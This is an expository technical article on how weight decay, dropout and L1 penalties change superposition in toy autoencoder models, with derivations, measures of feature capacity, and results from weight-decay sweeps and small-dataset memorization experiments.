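# How weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties change superposition in toy models

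## The toy model, the three penalties and the measures of superposition

Superposition is when a neural network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French", and a layer's dimensions are the numbers it outputs, one per neuron. A layer with m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network represents more than m features there, some of their directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a false signal, called interference, from any active feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's.

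Superposition matters mostly to people who try to work out what a trained network does by looking inside it. They could read off the features one neuron at a time if each feature had its own neuron, but they can't when there are more features than neurons.

The amount of superposition in a network depends on its data and on how developers train it. Three common training techniques are weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step; dropout, which switches off random neurons during training; and the L1 penalty, which raises the loss when activations are large. Developers mostly use the first two to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Both may also change which features the network stores and how it arranges them. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can count how many a penalty removes. Nobody can count this directly in a trained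 language model, because its true list of features is unknown.

### The autoencoder and its behaviour without a penalty

Most of these experiments start from a model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built at the AI company Anthropic. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, and each number counts as one feature. Feature i equals zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model computes

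h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h has only m entries, with m smaller than n; b is a list of n biases; and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The matrix W has one column per feature. Column w_i is the direction in the hidden layer along which the model writes feature i, and its length ‖w_i‖, the feature norm, sits near 1 when the model fully represents the feature and near 0 when it has dropped it. Training minimizes the average of

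Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

The model encodes and decodes features with the same matrix, which makes interference easy to see. Before the ReLU, output i equals ‖w_i‖² x_i, plus (w_i·w_j) x_j for every other feature j, plus the bias. The first term is the signal and the terms in w_i·w_j are the interference.

The ReLU at the output makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version of the model without it, which always stored only the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, negative interference on an inactive feature adds no error, because the output becomes zero, which is the correct value. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well.

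In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, which has two on/off features, each active with probability 1 − S, and a single hidden dimension. If the model uses the dimension for one feature and outputs zero for the other, its expected squared error is 1 − S. If it represents the two features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], it makes an error only when both are active, because they cancel and the model outputs zero for both. This happens with probability (1 − S)² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2(1 − S)². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever S is above one half. At S = 0.95, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping a feature. A purely linear readout of the same hidden number never recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however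 rare the features are.

The standard picture of the unpenalized model has five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found three arrangements as they made the features sparser:

- With dense inputs (S = 0), the two most important features get perpendicular directions and the model drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity the model stores four features as two antipodal pairs. Within a pair, one direction is the exact negative of the other. The least important feature is still missing.
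- At 90% sparsity it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with norms of 1, each direction has an overlap w_i·w_j of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two directions. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps, but the positive ones cause errors, which the trained model reduces with a slightly negative bias. The bias also lowers the active feature's own output, so the model lengthens the feature directions to compensate. A fully active feature reads out as ‖w_i‖² + b_i, which equals 1 when the squared norm is 1 − b_i, a little over 1. "Near 1" therefore includes norms somewhat above 1, and a change in norm does not always mean that the model has gained or lost a feature.

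Larger models behave similarly. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues saw antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity, and triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms elsewhere. A replication in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) confirmed that the number of features per dimension rises with sparsity. It found that superposition began at 1/(1 − S) ≈ 1.7 (roughly 41% sparsity) and moved beyond antipodal pairs at about 4 (roughly 75%). These thresholds vary between models, since the five-feature model above still has antipodal pairs at 80%. The shapes may generalize even less well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat polytopes were partly peculiar to their model, and Shi and colleagues point out that a different activation function or correlated features produce very different arrangements.

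### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features. It's tempting to treat such neurons as proof of superposition, and two neurons are enough to show why that fails. Let neuron 1 carry feature 1 and neuron 2 carry feature 2, so that W is the identity matrix. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

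Each neuron now responds to both features, but there is no superposition. The two feature directions are still perpendicular in the two-dimensional space and WᵀW is still the identity, so neither feature interferes with the other's readout.

Conversely, if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

Lawrence Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, collected further ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition, such as a network that multiplies two inputs x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting. The computation requires its neurons to respond to both x and y, and the problem has only two dimensions. Chan still thought that superposition probably causes a good part of the polysemanticity in real models, and had no demonstration of the alternative in them. Shi and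 colleagues have since adopted a definition of superposition with two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can recover every one of the features to a stated accuracy. This excludes the rotated pair, whose directions don't overlap. It also excludes overlapping directions from which no single decoder can recover all the features to that accuracy.

Rotating the autoencoder's hidden layer doesn't change its outputs or its loss, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW for any rotation O. Elhage and colleagues describe such a layer as having no privileged basis, meaning that the loss doesn't treat the axes of individual neurons differently from other directions. Whether a neuron in the unpenalized model looks polysemantic therefore depends mostly on the random initialization. A penalty can remove this symmetry, and the three penalties differ in whether they do.

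### Weight decay, dropout and the L1 penalty

Weight decay in its original form multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. With weights θ, learning rate α and loss f, the step is

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

A different recipe adds a squared-weight penalty to the loss, (λ′/2)‖θ‖², and then trains as usual. People often call both "weight decay". Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the two coincide for plain gradient descent if λ′ = λ/α, and that for optimizers such as Adam no value of λ′ makes them coincide. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. The remedy, AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately, after the division:

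θ ← θ − α m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − λθ

where m̂ and v̂ are Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) still takes the non-equivalence as its starting point. In a toy autoencoder one would expect it to matter for which features survive, because the weights of frequent, important features probably see the larger gradients.

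So a squared penalty of 0.01 in the loss and an AdamW coefficient of 0.01 are different interventions. Even two AdamW coefficients may not be comparable. In the formula above, λ = 0.1 removes a tenth of each weight at every step. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, multiply their coefficient γ by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.001 their γ = 0.1 removes one part in ten thousand. They also allow negative values, for which the update becomes

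w_i ← w_i − ηγ w_i (1/‖w_i‖ − 1)

with η the learning rate. This lengthens feature directions shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones, which is more specific than "growth" or "negative decay" would suggest. An experimenter who sets nothing may get some decay anyway: the documentation for PyTorch's *AdamW* gives a default coefficient of 0.01.

Dropout acts on the hidden activations. During training, each neuron j independently goes to zero with probability p, and the surviving neurons are scaled up to keep the average signal unchanged:

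h̃_j = r_j h_j/(1 − p), with r_j = 0 with probability p and r_j = 1 otherwise

The output is ReLU(Wᵀh̃ + b). After training, the model uses h instead of h̃. Dropout is a penalty only in a loose sense, because it adds noise rather than an explicit loss term. But the noise raises the expected error, more for some arrangements of features than for others.

The L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss:

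loss + λ Σ_j |h_j|

Elhage and colleagues reported in 2022 that an L1 penalty on the hidden activations readily eliminates superposition in their toy models but raises the loss. They interpreted the penalty as removing features whose importance falls below a threshold, especially features that do not line up with a neuron.

An L1 penalty on the weights, λ Σ|W_ji|, applies to a feature's direction at every training step, whether or not the feature occurs. The L1 penalty on activations applies only when the feature is active. A feature active alone with value x_i adds λ x_i times the sum of the absolute entries of w_i. Two features with identical directions add the same amount to the weight penalty, but if one occurs a hundred times less often, it adds roughly a hundredth as much to the activation penalty. When several features are active together, their contributions to a neuron can cancel,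 which lowers the activation penalty but does not change the weight penalty.

A 45-degree rotation takes a feature of norm 1 from direction (1, 0), where it lies entirely on one neuron, to direction (1, 1)/√2, where it is spread evenly over two. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, so a squared penalty preserves any rotational symmetry the model already has. (Adam rescales each weight separately, so the symmetry is exact for the loss but only approximate for the training run.) The sum of absolute values is 1 for the aligned feature and about 1.41 for the spread one, so both L1 penalties favour alignment with neurons. Dropout also creates a privileged basis, but for a single feature it favours spreading, because it removes the aligned feature entirely with probability p and the spread one only with probability p².

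There is one more L1 penalty in this literature, and it belongs to a different network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that takes the activations of an already trained network and rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, usually a list longer than m. The hope is that each learned direction matches one feature of the original network, so that the SAE undoes the superposition. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, the SAE computes a code z = ReLU(W_enc h + c), rebuilds the activation as ĥ = W_dec z, and minimizes

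‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k |z_k|

The L1 term in an SAE makes the description of h sparse but doesn't change h, because the original network has already finished training. Increasing λ in an SAE therefore changes only the description, whereas increasing it in a penalty on the network's own activations during training changes the activations.

### Counting features and measuring overlap

The simplest measure is the share of features the model represents. Liu and colleagues count the features whose norm is above 1/2 and divide by n. A share above m/n means the model stores more features than it has dimensions. The exact cutoff has little effect on the count because the norms in their trained models cluster near 0 and 1.

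Elhage and colleagues measured superposition by the number of dimensions per feature, m/‖W‖², where ‖W‖² is the sum of all squared entries of W. A represented feature contributes about 1 to that sum and a dropped one about 0, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. But m/‖W‖² also rises when every feature's norm shrinks. Bereska and colleagues note that multiplying the weights by a constant changes the inverse ratio, ‖W‖²/m, arbitrarily. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so by this measure a model under weight decay can appear to lose superposition while it keeps every feature in the same direction.

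Capacity avoids that problem. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. This is the fraction of one dimension that the feature has to itself. It equals 1 when w_i is perpendicular to every other feature direction, falls as others overlap it, and counts as 0 for a dropped feature. The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Elhage and colleagues had arrived at the same quantity in a slightly different form, as Shi and colleagues show by multiplying its numerator and denominator by ‖w_i‖². An antipodal pair gives each member 1/2, a triangle gives 2/3 and a tetrahedron 3/4. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, have since proved that when the toy model uses up its whole capacity,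 its features must fall into separate, evenly spread groups of this kind.

Neither rotating W nor rescaling it changes capacity. That is a strength under weight decay and also a blind spot, because a feature with a norm of 0.01 that is perpendicular to everything else scores a perfect 1. Capacity needs the norms beside it. Direct calculation for five features in two dimensions shows how the measures come apart:

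| Arrangement | Share with norm above 1/2 | m/‖W‖² | Capacity of each stored feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, norm 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Two antipodal pairs, norm 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon, norm 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon, norm 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon, norm 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.50 | 0.4 |

When the features in a pentagon have norms of 0.7, m/‖W‖² is closer to its value for two perpendicular unit-norm features than to its value for a unit-norm pentagon. At norms of 0.4, the share of represented features falls to zero, although the angles between the features are unchanged.

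Scherlis and colleagues also used capacity to explain which features a network leaves out. The network has m dimensions of capacity to divide among its features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares dimensions; otherwise, moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would lower the loss faster than this common rate even once it has one, and it gets nothing if even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss more slowly. Features share dimensions when each extra bit of capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. If each extra bit lowers it by more, every feature gets either a full dimension or nothing.

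They solved this exactly for a model with squared activations, where sharing depends on the kurtosis k of the inputs. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature's value when the values have mean 0 and variance 1, and it grows as features become rarer. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. Above 3, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2τ/(k − 1) and τ, where τ is a threshold set by the total budget. At k = 11, this range is from τ/5 to τ. The formula does not carry over to the ReLU autoencoder, but the ordering matches what Elhage and colleagues saw, with dedicated dimensions for the most important features, shared dimensions for the middle ones and none for the least important.

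Geometry also limits how well any arrangement can do. Among n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, at least one pair must satisfy

|w_i·w_j| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For five vectors in a plane, the bound is about 0.61, well below the pentagon's largest overlap of 0.81. Reaching the bound requires every pair to overlap equally, which Liu and colleagues note is possible only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. In a plane the limit is three vectors, and the triangle does reach its bound of 0.5. The pentagon minimizes the sum of the squared overlaps, and its large overlaps are the negative ones, which the ReLU removes most easily. When n is far larger than m, the bound approaches 1/√m, or about 0.03 for a thousand dimensions, so wide layers can hold a great many features with little interference between any two.

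All of these measures need the feature directions, which nobody has for a real network. Bereska and colleagues estimate superposition from SAE activations instead. They run many inputs through the network and its SAE, add up the absolute activation of each learned direction, and divide by the grand total to get shares p_k. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

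F = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives effective features per neuron. Bereska and colleagues take a value above 1 to indicate superposition.

In toy models with known features, this estimate has a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Unlike a count, F gives little weight to rare or weak features, so it can fall because the network dropped features or because a few features came to dominate the activations. F also depends on the size of the SAE's list and the strength of its L1 term, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing F only between networks analysed with identical SAE settings.

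## Weight decay as a control on how many features are stored

Weight decay penalizes every feature a network stores, because storing a feature requires nonzero weights. For a single feature in the toy autoencoder, the effect can be calculated by hand. Decay shrinks the feature slightly if it is common and important, and removes it if it is rare or unimportant. The calculation is much harder when a thousand features share a few dozen dimensions, so the evidence there comes mostly from experiments.

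### Why decay removes features instead of only shrinking them

The following is a direct calculation, not a published result, and it applies to a squared penalty in the loss rather than to AdamW. Take one feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and set its bias to zero. The model reads the feature out as s·x_i, where s = ‖w_i‖², so a fraction 1 − s of the value goes missing. The expected loss from this is c(1 − s)², where c is the feature's importance times its frequency times the mean square of its value when active. A penalty of λ‖w_i‖² adds λs, which makes the total

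c(1 − s)² + λs

Since s can't be negative, the total is lowest at

s = max(0, 1 − λ/(2c))

Suppose λ = 0.01, the importance is 1, and active values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that their mean square is 1/3. Then the result depends only on how often the feature occurs:

| Share of inputs on which the feature is active | s | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.84 |
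| 3% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5% or less | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs on a tenth of inputs keeps most of its norm, while one that occurs on a hundredth disappears.

A squared penalty doesn't usually set weights to exactly zero. In linear regression, its slope vanishes as a weight approaches zero, so some small weight is always worth keeping. The autoencoder is different because it uses w_i twice, once to write the feature and once to read it. The strength of the readout, s, is therefore ‖w_i‖², and a penalty on the squared norm is a penalty on s itself, with the same slope λ all the way down to zero. Increasing s from zero initially lowers the loss at a rate of 2c, so if λ is larger than 2c, the penalty rises faster than the loss falls. Separate matrices for writing and reading would give the same kind of threshold. With a writing vector u and a reading vector v, the smallest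 possible ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² for a readout of u·v = s is 2s, which is again proportional to s.

The width m doesn't appear in the formula because an isolated feature doesn't interfere with any others. Interference has only a small effect on the threshold in the earlier example of two on/off features with a single hidden dimension, each active on 5% of inputs and with no biases. Direct calculation shows that the total of loss and penalty is lowest when the model stores both features in opposite directions for λ below about 0.085, one feature for λ between 0.085 and 0.1, and neither above 0.1. Both features are active together on only 0.25% of inputs, so sharing the dimension adds little loss, and the model drops a feature almost entirely because of the penalty. A penalty strong enough to end superposition is therefore almost strong enough to remove both features. Unequal frequencies widen the range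 of λ in which the model stores only one feature, since the rarer feature reaches its threshold first.

These thresholds do not carry over to AdamW. At each step, AdamW shrinks a weight by ηγ times its value, where η is the learning rate and γ the decay coefficient. It also applies a gradient update whose size is η times the ratio of the average gradient to the gradient's usual size. The weight settles where this ratio balances γ times the weight. Increasing a feature's importance scales up both the average gradient and its usual size, so importance partly cancels out. Rare features still have a smaller ratio because their gradients are noisier. One would expect AdamW to also drop rare features first, but at a threshold that depends on gradient noise and therefore on batch size.

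### A sweep of the decay coefficient from −1 to 1

In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment on how weight decay affects the number of features stored. They trained autoencoders with n = 1000 features and widths m of 10, 15, 25, 39, 63 and 100. On average, one feature was active per input, and active values were drawn uniformly from 0 to 2. The i-th most frequent feature was active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. All features are equally common at α = 0, while at α = 1 the most common feature is active on about 13% of inputs and the hundredth on about 0.13%. They tested 17 values of α and ten decay coefficients at each width, for a total of 1,020 combinations.

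Each of the 20,000 training steps used 2,048 newly generated inputs, so the models had no fixed training set to overfit. Reduced overfitting, the usual reason for applying weight decay, therefore cannot explain any of the sweep's results.

The ten coefficients ran from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.22, and the positive ones are ordinary AdamW decay. The learning rate peaked at 0.01, so γ = 1 removed at most 1% of each weight per step. Over a full run on the published schedule, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by a factor of roughly e^(100γ), which is about 60,000 at the weakest positive setting, γ = 0.11. Even weak decay could therefore erase a feature during a run unless the gradient kept restoring its weights.

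The negative half of the sweep replaces decay with a pull toward length 1, which acts on rare and common features alike. Even a feature that never occurred would end up with a norm near 1 and be counted among those with norm above 1/2. The experimenters therefore partly imposed the high count at the negative end. The count is still informative because the loss was lower at that end in Liu and colleagues' larger models, so the extra features evidently helped reconstruction.

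Raising the coefficient γ smoothly reduced the share of features the models stored. At γ = −1 they stored essentially all 1000 features, even with only ten dimensions. With substantial positive decay, the share fell to around m/n, or roughly one feature per dimension. This pattern held at every width and for every α. Liu and colleagues also trained a second set of models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, using three different frequency laws. These models stored all the features at γ = −1 and a share close to m/n at γ = 0.1.

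Under positive decay the norms fell into two clumps, one near 0 and one near 1, with little between them. The models generally dropped the rarest features first, as the single-feature calculation suggests, although they didn't keep exactly the most frequent ones. The calculation can't explain why the number of stored features stayed close to m, because it sets a threshold on frequency regardless of how much room there is. Competition between features must therefore matter in these models.

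Weight decay can remove superposition, but too much can leave dimensions unused. Liu and colleagues compared each trained WᵀW with the ideal case, in which the m most frequent features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and all others are zero. The closest matches had γ near 0.5. With less decay, some overlap could remain, and with more, the models dropped features they could have stored without interference. At γ near 1 and α above 1, some models stored fewer than m features, and the number stored sometimes did not rise when the width increased.

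### What happens with no decay

The sweep's ten coefficients did not include zero, the setting that would separate the effect of decay from the effect of the data. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) tested that setting by training the same autoencoder with plain Adam and no weight decay. Most of their models had 10,000 features. In the basic experiment, all features were equally common, and an average of E = 50 were active per input.

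Without weight decay, narrow models still left features out. Although every feature had the same frequency and importance, the norms split into a group near zero and a group of order 1. All of the feature vectors started with length 1, so the gradient of the reconstruction loss must have shrunk the missing ones. A split into stored and dropped features is therefore not evidence of weight decay. The narrow models were still in superposition, because they always stored more than m features. Wider models stored more features, and above a critical width they stored all of them.

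The explanation is a trade between two errors. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount, set by how often it occurs and how large its values are. Storing it costs interference, which grows with the number of features active at once and shrinks with the width. Guo and colleagues approximated the interference as random noise and estimated the critical width as

m* ≈ C · E ln(n/E)

where C is a constant that depends on the spread of the feature values. It comes to 1 in the large-scale limit for values between 0 and 2. With E = 50 and n = 10,000 this gives about 265, and the trained models were storing all features by a width of 350. The limiting formula is crude (it gets the dependence on the spread of values wrong), but a fuller numerical version of the same approximation followed the trained models well.

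The derivation contains a factor of 2 that is easy to miss. Under the limiting formula, storing all the features and storing none give the same loss at a width of about 132. Storing the last feature doesn't reduce the loss until the width is twice that, about 264, because each added feature also adds noise to the readouts of all the others.

Guo and colleagues also showed why a model without weight decay always ends up with some superposition when its features are independent and rare. As with two features sharing one dimension, adding a feature opposite to an existing one reduces error in proportion to p, the probability that the new feature is active, and adds error only of order p². For each stored feature, weight decay adds a penalty that doesn't depend on p, so storing another feature can increase the total loss.

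For the earlier sweep's settings, E = 1 and n = 1000, the formula gives a critical width of about 7, below the narrowest model that Liu and colleagues trained. This suggests their models would have stored most features even without decay. It's only a hint, because the derivation assumes many active features per input, and unequal frequencies raise the critical width. But if it is right, ordinary decay accounts for most of the change across the sweep, and the pull toward length 1 mainly keeps the models close to the state they would reach without it.

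Decay also seems to sharpen the line between stored and dropped features. Without decay, Guo and colleagues found two distinct groups only when the frequencies were not too uneven (an exponent α up to about 1). At α = 2, the norms in their narrow models varied continuously from common features to rare ones. With decay of γ ≈ 0.55, Liu and colleagues found norms near 0 or near 1 up to α = 2. Both experiments averaged one active feature per input, but the newer experiment had ten times as many features. A plausible reason for the sharper line is that, in the single-feature formula, intermediate norms occur only in a narrow band of frequencies just above the threshold, and norms below that band are exactly zero.

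### How the stored features share the space

When a model stores far more features than it has dimensions, every feature's direction must overlap with some of the others, but the overlaps need not be equal. In the models with negative γ, Liu and colleagues again found two clumps of norms, this time on either side of 1. They called the features with norms above 1 strongly represented and those with norms below 1 weakly represented. The more frequent features tended to have norms a little above 1 and the rarer ones a little below.

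The strongly represented features were nearly perpendicular to one another. Their mean squared overlap closely followed the geometric minimum, so a typical overlap was about 1/√m, or 0.1 for m = 100. Their overlaps also varied less than those of random directions unless the frequencies were very uneven, which means that training had not arranged them at random. The weakly represented features had larger overlaps.

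The number of strongly represented features was roughly m²/2, up to the limit of n. This is close to m(m + 1)/2, the largest number of directions that can all overlap equally. In a model with 1000 features, m²/2 gives about 50 strongly represented features at m = 10, 310 at m = 25 and 760 at m = 39, and all of them fit at m = 63. The match is approximate, and Liu and colleagues considered the division into two groups too simple. They suspected that the space a feature gets declines gradually as the feature becomes rarer.

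The results without decay support that suspicion. Guo and colleagues studied models that stored every feature, with mildly uneven feature frequencies (α = 0.2). More frequent features occupied more of a dimension and received less interference, as expected, but their norms were slightly *smaller*, the opposite of the pattern at negative γ. With less interference to filter out, a frequent feature needs a less negative bias, and so less extra length to offset it. The two experiments differ both in the pull toward length 1 and in how uneven the frequencies were, so it isn't clear which difference reverses the order. Either way, a feature with a norm of 1.1 isn't necessarily stored better than one with a norm of 0.95.

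### What each regime costs in loss

When decay has removed most of the superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from features the model doesn't store. If it reconstructs the K most frequent features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest, the loss is

(4/3) Σ_{i>K} p_i

where p_i is the probability that feature i is active and 4/3 is the mean square of a value drawn evenly from 0 to 2. Liu and colleagues put the measured number of stored features into this formula (with an integral in place of the sum), and it matched the losses of the models with positive γ closely. The actual losses were slightly higher because the models sometimes stored a rarer feature in place of a more common one.

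How much a wider model helps then depends entirely on the tail of rare features. For α above 1, the total frequency of the features after the m-th, and with it the loss, falls roughly as m^−(α−1). Liu and colleagues confirmed this exponent in the nine combinations of γ and α closest to having no superposition. At α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 29%. At α = 1 the loss doesn't follow a power law, but it can still be calculated. With 1000 features, an ideal model without superposition has a loss of about 0.81 at m = 10 and 0.41 at m = 100, so ten times the width roughly halves the loss.

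In strong superposition the model stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlap between them. The loss depends on the squared overlap, which is about 1/m, where m is the model's width, so the loss also falls as 1/m. In models with 10,240 features, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to an inverse power of the width. They found exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. They also found an exponent near 1 in language models.

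The 1/m rule also holds without the artificial pull toward unit norms that these models had. Guo and colleagues found the same scaling with no weight decay once the width was above its critical value. Below that value, increasing the width hardly reduced the loss, because most of the loss came from dropped features.

For very uneven frequencies the loss in strong superposition fell faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues summarized their measurements as

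exponent ≈ max(1, 2(α − 1))

which changes from one expression to the other at α = 1.5. The second expression has a simple motivation. If about m²/2 features are strongly represented, the total frequency of the rest is proportional to (m²)^−(α−1), which is m^−2(α−1). In the worst case the overlaps among those remaining features don't shrink at all as the model widens, and their share of the loss follows this total.

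It is odd that the exponent is the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). If the loss were the sum of a 1/m part and an m^−2(α−1) part, the part that falls more slowly would dominate in wide models, and the exponent would be the *smaller* of the two. For α below 1.5, the explanation is probably that the worst case doesn't occur, since Liu and colleagues found that the mean squared overlap across all features also falls as 1/m. For α above 1.5, the overlaps of the most common features probably shrink faster than average, and those features make up most of the loss. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with widths from 50 to 150, where all 1000 features have room to be strongly represented, the exponent stayed near 1 for α below 1.5. For larger α, it still rose with α, but by less than 2(α − 1) does. The 2(α − 1) part of the rule therefore seems to depend on the range of widths.

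The 1/m rule holds only approximately in later measurements. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) fitted the final loss of a related model at widths from 32 to 512 and found an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. The paper presents this as agreement with Liu and colleagues, but the fit is clearly steeper than 1/m. The estimated effect of input density changed more. Liu and colleagues found a loss roughly proportional to E, the average number of active features, for E between 1 and about 7.5. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the loss grew in proportion to E when the model dropped most features, but nearly as E² when it stored them all. Doubling the number of active features doubles the number of readouts the model must get right and roughly doubles the squared interference in each. Liu and colleagues may have found a linear relationship because they used uneven feature frequencies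 and a smaller range of E.

### How much of this has a proof

Liu and colleagues worked "without rigorously solving the toy model". They could not find the W and b that minimize the loss, and they called their rule for the exponent an observation. Guo and colleagues' theory goes further by predicting the critical width and the loss on both sides of it, but it replaces the actual interference with Gaussian noise. In trained models, the interference becomes lopsided as the width grows relative to the number of features, with fewer large positive values than a Gaussian would have. Those are the values that get past the ReLU, so the theory slightly overestimates the loss.

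In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) studied a simpler version of the model. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, removed the biases, and made all features equally important and symmetric around zero. They proved bounds on how far the best possible W can lower the loss compared with always outputting zero. With perpendicular features, the reduction is at most of order pm, where p is the probability that a feature is active. Superposition can increase the reduction to order pm^q if there are more than m^q features and p is below about m^−q. For a cubic activation (q = 3) and ten dimensions (m = 10), this reduction is larger by a factor of order 100.

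To prove that superposition can do this well, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner constructed m^q directions whose pairwise overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps of the same order in trained networks. For less sparse inputs, there is a gap between Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's upper and lower bounds, and their simulations at m = 10 and m = 15 did not settle which bound is closer to the true value.

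*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) keeps the ReLU and the biases. It studies when some choice of W and b can represent every sparse input well, rather than which choice gives the lowest average squared error. It describes an earlier large-scale analysis, of a model with separate encoding and decoding matrices, as heuristic.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's bounds and Guo and colleagues' theory both concern the reconstruction loss without a decay term. They explain why an unpenalized model stores more features than it has dimensions. Finding out how many features remain at a given decay coefficient still requires training the model.

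## Weight decay when training data are few: storing examples or storing features

Liu and colleagues drew new inputs at every training step, so their models gained nothing by memorizing inputs. On a fixed dataset, a model can lower its training loss by memorizing the examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy autoencoder on fixed datasets of many sizes. On the small datasets, the model stored the training examples in superposition instead of the features.

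### How two dimensions can hold many examples

Each input had n = 10,000 equally important features with a sparsity of S = 0.999, so about ten were active at once. Henighan and colleagues rescaled every input to length 1 and, in their main experiments, gave the hidden layer only m = 2 dimensions. They trained the models with AdamW for 50,000 updates, each using the whole dataset.

Two such inputs share an active feature only about 1% of the time, so they are almost always perpendicular. An example in a small dataset therefore behaves like the kind of feature for which superposition works best. It is extremely rare, occurring on one input in T, where T is the size of the dataset, and it never occurs together with another example.

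Direct calculation shows what memorizing costs. Suppose the T examples are perpendicular and the model places their hidden vectors h = Wx at the corners of a regular polygon of radius r. Before the ReLU, the output is a mixture of all T examples, and the correct one has the largest share. A negative bias can cancel the share of the two nearest neighbours, and the ReLU then removes every example except the correct one. The reconstruction is exact if

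r²(1 − cos(2π/T)) = 1

This works for any T, given unlimited numerical precision, but as T increases, the corners get closer together and the radius has to grow. The sum of squared weights is Tr², which is about 7 for five examples, 52 for ten and 1,370 for thirty. Weight decay should therefore make memorization harder as the dataset grows. In the trained models, the hidden vectors were longest at about 30 examples and much shorter once the dataset was large.

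### From examples to features as the dataset grows

To see what a model had stored, Henighan and colleagues extended the capacity measure from features to examples. With h_a as the hidden vector of example a, and ĥ_a as the same vector scaled to length 1, the dimensionality of the example is

D_a = ‖h_a‖² / Σ_b (ĥ_a·h_b)²

where the sum runs over all training examples, including a itself. In a regular polygon in two dimensions, every example gets 2/T of a dimension.

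In the small datasets, each example's dimensionality was close to 2/T, while each feature's was very small. The columns of W looked scattered, and only a plot of the hidden vectors showed the polygon. In the large datasets, five features formed a pentagon and the model largely ignored the other 9,995. Each of the five had somewhat less than the expected 2/5 of a dimension, probably because the small overlaps with thousands of ignored features add up.

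Between these two regimes, from roughly 700 to 5,000 examples, the models stored neither examples nor features cleanly, and the loss on new inputs peaked. This is a form of double descent, in which test loss rises with more data before it falls. Henighan and colleagues averaged results over four randomly drawn datasets at each size to check that the peak wasn't an accident of one dataset. They also found the peak at other hidden-layer widths, and in some ranges, adding data or widening the hidden layer increased the test loss.

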